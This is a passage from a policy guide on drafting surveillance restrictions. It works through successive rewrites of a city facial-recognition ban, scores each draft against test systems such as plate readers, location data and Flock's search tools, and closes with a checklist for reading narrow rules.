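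Triggers based on system updates, such as a new data source, output type or connection, would have caught most of the changes to Eurodac. They would also have caught Flock's new search function, and a new hotlist if the rule counts a list as a data source. They would have missed the Singaporean murder inquiry and the searches made on behalf of immigration agents, because the software stayed the same and only the purpose changed. A rule therefore also needs a trigger for new purposes and new users, including anyone on whose behalf an officer searches.

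### Letting useful changes through

Some later uses deserve approval. Balakrishnan asked Parliament who would refuse to unlock a TraceTogether token if a kidnapped child's parents begged the police to do so. Eurodac's newer purposes include tracing missing children. Missouri's governor, who imposed the new limits on plate readers, still called the readers an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool".

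The public may support such uses if officials are open about them. Singh reported that a few Singaporeans told him they would have accepted police access for the seven categories of crime if the government had announced it at the start. Fortune (2021) reported that public support fell after the disclosure, yet in the following month 390,000 people joined the programme and only 350 asked the government to delete their data. But joining is weak evidence of approval. Singh mentioned people who opened the app to enter a building and then switched off Bluetooth, which stopped it from recording contacts.

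Claims that a new use is valuable also need evidence. In Parliament, Tan defended police access by citing a hypothetical terrorist attack, while the one real police request had produced no useful data. A council could ask for a trial period with published results before making a use permanent.

A clause could read: "The agency may use this system only for the purposes listed here, whatever powers another law gives it. To add a purpose, a data source or a group of users, the agency must publish its reasons and evidence and win a council vote. The new use covers only data collected after the vote, and ends after two years unless the council renews it."

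Limiting a new use to data collected afterwards would have kept Eurodac's older fingerprints away from police, but it would have made the database less useful to them for up to ten years. In an emergency, such as the kidnapped child's case, a judge could allow a single search before any vote. The agency would have to report the search within 30 days and could not cite it later as a precedent.

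## A worked draft: rewriting a city surveillance ban and testing it

Suppose a city council wants to improve a one-sentence rule, "The city shall not use facial recognition technology." The council has written down its aim that the city should not identify residents in public or follow them there without a warrant. The drafter can use this aim to decide which systems the rule should cover before rewriting the rule.

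The council agrees on twelve test systems. Eight should need a warrant:

- live face matching on street cameras
- face matching on stored footage
- a face search that county police run because the city's police asked them to
- a search across cameras by clothing and build, like Veritone's Track
- gait matching
- phone-location data that the city buys from a broker
- a language model that searches footage by written description
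- licence-plate sightings that software joins across cameras into a trail

The other four should stay legal: software that counts people at a festival, software that blurs faces before the city releases a video, staff phones that unlock by face, and a face search for a missing child under a warrant.

A draft gets one error for each of the eight systems it fails to ban and each of the four it wrongly bans. Wording that leaves real doubt about a system also counts as an error, because the city's own lawyers will usually be the first to resolve it. Counting all twelve systems equally is crude, because failing to ban live face matching does more harm than banning a phone feature.

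### The original sentence

> The city shall not use facial recognition technology.

This wording catches live and stored face matching but misses the other six. It misses the county search because of the verb "use", which New Orleans police read as not covering a photo sent to someone else's system. The City of Somerville (2019), in Massachusetts, avoided this problem with a ban that is not much longer. Its ban also forbids officials to use "any information obtained from" a face surveillance system, which would include the county's results.

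The remaining five systems don't compare faces. Police relied on the same distinction when Boston wrote its ban. Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) records that police representatives wanted to keep BriefCam, a video search program, and explained that the licence let them switch off its face functions and use the rest for object recognition and video summaries.

The sentence also wrongly catches the staff phones and the search for the missing child, because it has no exceptions. It makes eight errors.

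### A longer list of techniques

> The city shall not use any automated process that identifies a person, or captures information about a person, from the person's face, gait, build, clothing or licence plate.

The phrase about capturing information comes from Boston's definition, which covers only faces. With the longer list, the rule also covers gait matching, the clothing search and the plate trails. Legislatures do extend bans one technique at a time. The Vermont General Assembly's *Prohibition on use of automated law enforcement* forbids, in a single sentence, state and local agencies to "use automated license plate recognition systems" or automated traffic enforcement. Its start date is conditional, either July 2025 or July 2027.

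The list still misses the county search, because the verb hasn't changed, and the phone-location data, which involves no camera. It also misses the language model. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police have used Flock Safety's plain-language search at least hundreds of times to look for people. One search was for a "person on skateboard", but the list covers only faces, gait, build, clothing and licence plates. Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, advertises the search as working "without facial recognition". The drafter could add possessions and phones to the list, but would have to amend it again for the next product.

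Blurring software is now a problem because it has to find each face and record its position in every frame, which arguably captures information about a person. Boston's council exempted redaction software from its ban, but only if the software cannot perform face surveillance, so an editing package that does both would not qualify. The crowd counter is safe because it records a total, not information about a person. With the phones and the child search still caught, the list has six errors.

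### A rule about the result

The third draft stops naming techniques. It describes the result the council wants to prevent and sets an influence threshold.

> 1. The city shall not use software to identify or follow a person in a public place without a warrant.
> 2. Clause 1 applies whatever technique or data the software uses, whenever its output materially influences whom a city employee identifies or follows, even if the employee makes the final decision.
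> 3. The city shall not ask for, buy or regularly receive from anyone else a result that it may not produce itself.
> 4. The rule does not cover a device that recognises its own user, or software that only counts people or hides their faces.
> 5. Before a system outside the rule gains a new data source, type of output, connection, purpose or group of users, the city must check it against the rule again and publish the answer.

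The phrase "regularly receive" is based on San Francisco's code, which requires approval for any agreement under which an outsider regularly supplies a department with surveillance data. It would cover a steady stream of tips from a private camera network but not a shopkeeper who hands over one video.

Clause 2 covers the clothing search and the language model, even though neither outputs a name, because police use both to find out who someone is and the software selects which pictures they look at.

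| System | Original sentence | Longer list | Result rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Should be covered* | | | |
| Live face matching | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Face matching on stored footage | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| County search at the city's request | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Clothing and build | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Gait matching | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Purchased phone-location data | Missed | Missed | Caught |
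| Language model searching by description | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Joined licence-plate trails | Missed | Caught | Doubtful |
| *Should be allowed* | | | |
| Crowd counting | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Face blurring | Allowed | Caught wrongly | Allowed |
| Staff phone unlocking | Caught wrongly | Caught wrongly | Allowed |
| Missing child, under a warrant | Caught wrongly | Caught wrongly | Allowed |
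| **Errors** | **8** | **6** | **1** |

The result rule made only one error, but the drafter wrote it with the twelve systems in view, so this is weaker evidence that the rule works than it seems. A fairer test would challenge the rule with systems and arguments that the council did not choose.

### The vaguest word

It is unclear how "follow" applies to plate records, and two federal judges recently disagreed about almost the same question under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on government searches. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy's plate search in a drug case. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), the deputy had received a month of records with more than fifty sightings of one car in several states, and Hill saw no apparent reason for the search beyond the car's California plate.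 In November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and described a plate record as "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time".

Smalley (2026) explains in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie v. United States*, decided that June. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) held there that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location history. Such records often contain a position every two minutes, an average of 720 a day, while Hill's fifty sightings come to fewer than two a day. The Court also stressed that a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices, unlike a car on a public road. A city lawyer could therefore accept that phone data follows a person but deny that plate records do.

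Counting joined records works better than setting a minimum number of hours, because two sightings in different places already show a movement. The Court explained the problem with an hours threshold when it rejected a similar proposal from the government. If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and so see all but thirty minutes of a twelve-and-a-half-hour stretch without either request exceeding the limit.

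The word "warrant" is also loose. The police in *Chatrie* had a warrant that described a place, covering every phone within 150 metres of a robbed credit union during one hour. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, which the police narrowed to nine and then three, including Chatrie. The Court did not decide whether such a warrant is valid. Under the result rule, the city could get a warrant for everyone who crossed a square.

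### A system that escapes

The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* describes a newer product, OS Investigate, that lets police search by patterns of movement without starting from a plate, name or crime. For example, they might ask for cars that stopped near several warehouses late at night.

Under the result rule, a department could argue that it wasn't following anyone, because it had no particular person in mind, and that it identified someone only when an officer chose a car from the list and looked up the owner. The counterargument is that the software's list materially influenced the officer's choice. The rule's wording doesn't settle the dispute, so the tool counts as a miss.

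WIRED's reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The files showed the search forms and the intended workflow but not the checks on Flock's servers, so they are good evidence of what the company designed but weak evidence of how police use the tool.

### A harmless system that the rule burdens

A city car park uses cameras to read each licence plate on entry and exit, then bills the owner. This identifies a person in a public place without a warrant, so the result rule bans it, though nobody on the council intended that.

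Broad rules on surveillance technology create this kind of work in practice, and San Francisco had to lighten its ordinance five years after passing it. The Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) reduced reporting burdens, clarified the exceptions, and required a report on existing technology still awaiting approval.

### What a court or auditor would need

To apply "materially influences", an auditor would have to measure how officers respond to opposite answers from the software. That would mean planting false sightings in a live investigation, which a police force can't do. The drafter would do better to name types of output, such as matches and rankings.

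Auditors would also need to know who asked for each search. Vermont has restricted plate readers since 2013, but VTDigger found that police there had obtained more than 100 searches of Flock's network since 2023 through a non-profit intelligence hub that serves New England forces. Vermont's law did not mention national camera networks, which did not exist when legislators wrote it. The journalists could trace the searches because the hub's analysts often typed the requesting agency into the reason field. In 16 cases the analysts did not name a specific department, which a stricter log would have required them to do.

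Courts can enforce the ban only if someone brings a case. In Boston anyone may sue over a violation, and the city pays the lawyers of a plaintiff who wins. Boston and Somerville also exclude unlawfully obtained evidence, but only from proceedings under the city's own jurisdiction, so the rule probably doesn't apply in most criminal trials. The draft also needs judges to consider warrant applications. Judges in New Orleans objected to a similar role, so the council should ask local judges whether they would do this.

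### The revision

> 1. The city must not use software to identify or follow a person in a public place without a warrant that names or describes that person.
> 2. To identify a person is to link a record of them to a name, address or account. To follow a person is to link records that show the same person, vehicle or device in different places or on different days.
> 3. The rule covers software that matches, ranks or selects the records, whatever technique or data it uses, even if an employee makes the final link.
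> 4. The city must not ask for, buy or regularly receive from anyone else a result that it may not produce itself.
> 5. The rule does not cover a device that recognises its own user, software that only counts people or hides their faces, or a payment system that deletes each record within a day of payment and allows no other search.
> 6. If waiting for a warrant would endanger someone's life or safety, an officer may search first and must apply for the warrant within 48 hours.
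> 7. Before a system outside the rule gains a new data source, type of output, connection, purpose or group of users, the city must check it against the rule again and publish its finding.
> 8. The city must log each search, with the query, the warrant, the person who requested it and any outside agency involved. An auditor from outside the police must check the log every year. Any resident may sue to enforce this rule.

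The ban now clearly covers plate trails, because they link records of one vehicle in different places. It also clearly covers the movement search, which has to link records in the same way to find a pattern. The table adds that search and the car park to the original twelve systems. The longer list covers the movement search only because the cameras that supply its data read licence plates.

| Draft | Missed | Caught wrongly | Errors in 14 |
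|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Longer list | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Result rule | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Revision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The revision's zero errors make it look better than it is, because the drafter has now seen all fourteen systems. It is easy to find two more that it gets wrong. An officer could search one afternoon's footage from a single camera for everyone wearing a party badge, and print one picture of each. No clause stops this, because the search links no records or names, though the officer might then recognise a neighbour. The example is realistic, since 404 Media reports that some Flock searches have mentioned signs of a person's political affiliation. The revision would also ban cameras that time cars between two points to catch speeding drivers, which many councils would consider ordinary traffic enforcement. With these two systems added, the revision makes two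 errors in sixteen.

### Choices that belong to the council

Better drafting could exempt the speed cameras in a few words. Other questions have no drafting answer, because they depend on what residents value.

*Whether to require a warrant at all.* Tokson reports in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts, while defenders cite studies suggesting that the cameras can reduce car theft. A Vermont case supports both sides. An investigator posing as a 13-year-old girl used the New England hub to trace a man who had sent sexual messages. Within an hour the investigator had the man's photograph and a plate on a nationwide alert list, and the man later pleaded guilty. But police tracked the car for a month, and it belonged to a relative. VTDigger knows of no investigation into that person.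 The messages might well have persuaded a judge to issue a warrant, so the revision would probably have slowed the police but not lost them the case.

The city must decide whether to allow searches for unknown people near a crime. Requiring a warrant to describe a person would rule out the kind of search that led police to Chatrie when they had no other leads. It would also protect people like the 18 other phone users whose data Google first handed over.

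Boston's later ordinance on surveillance oversight (City of Boston, 2022) included the danger of "significant property damage or loss" in its definition of an emergency. The revision covers only danger to people, so police could not skip the warrant to stop a burglary.

The city has to decide whether to bar data purchases that federal law allows. *Chatrie* concerned data that police had demanded from Google rather than bought. According to the ACLU, a bill to stop the government from buying such data passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many apps still collect their users' locations, so the market for location data is unlikely to disappear.

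Closing the party-badge gap would also stop an officer from searching without a warrant through one street's footage for a robber in a grey shirt. The council has to decide whether losing such searches would be worse than leaving the gap open.

*Whether to restrict private businesses.* Boston City Council's committee report describes one amendment as extending the ban to private surveillance allowed by a government permit. But the ordinance's text covers third parties only when they act on the city's behalf, so a concert promoter with a city permit could apparently still scan faces for its own purposes. The revision keeps this limit, restricting private surveillance only when the city asks for or regularly receives the results.

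A council could also drop the ban and decide case by case. Urbana, Illinois, passed an ordinance in August 2026 that requires council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. With this approach, a council doesn't have to predict what future products will do, but residents' protection depends on how it votes each time.

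### A checklist for reading a narrow restriction

These questions apply equally to a treaty, a contract or a company's pledge.

1. What outcome did the drafters want to prevent, and did they write it down?
2. Which step of the decision chain does the named function cover, and which adjacent systems feed it?
3. Could someone reach the same outcome with another technique or another kind of data?
4. How much influence brings a system under the rule, and can anyone outside the organisation check it?
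5. If human approval exempts a system, what must the person see, and do they have the time and authority to refuse?
6. May the people bound by the rule ask someone else for the result, buy it or accept it as a gift?
7. Who checks again when the data, software, purpose or users change?
8. Which harmless systems does the wording catch?
9. Who keeps the records, who can bring a complaint, and who can change the rule without anyone else's consent?
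10. How does the rule do on a dozen real systems, some of which it should allow, if somebody other than the drafter picks them?
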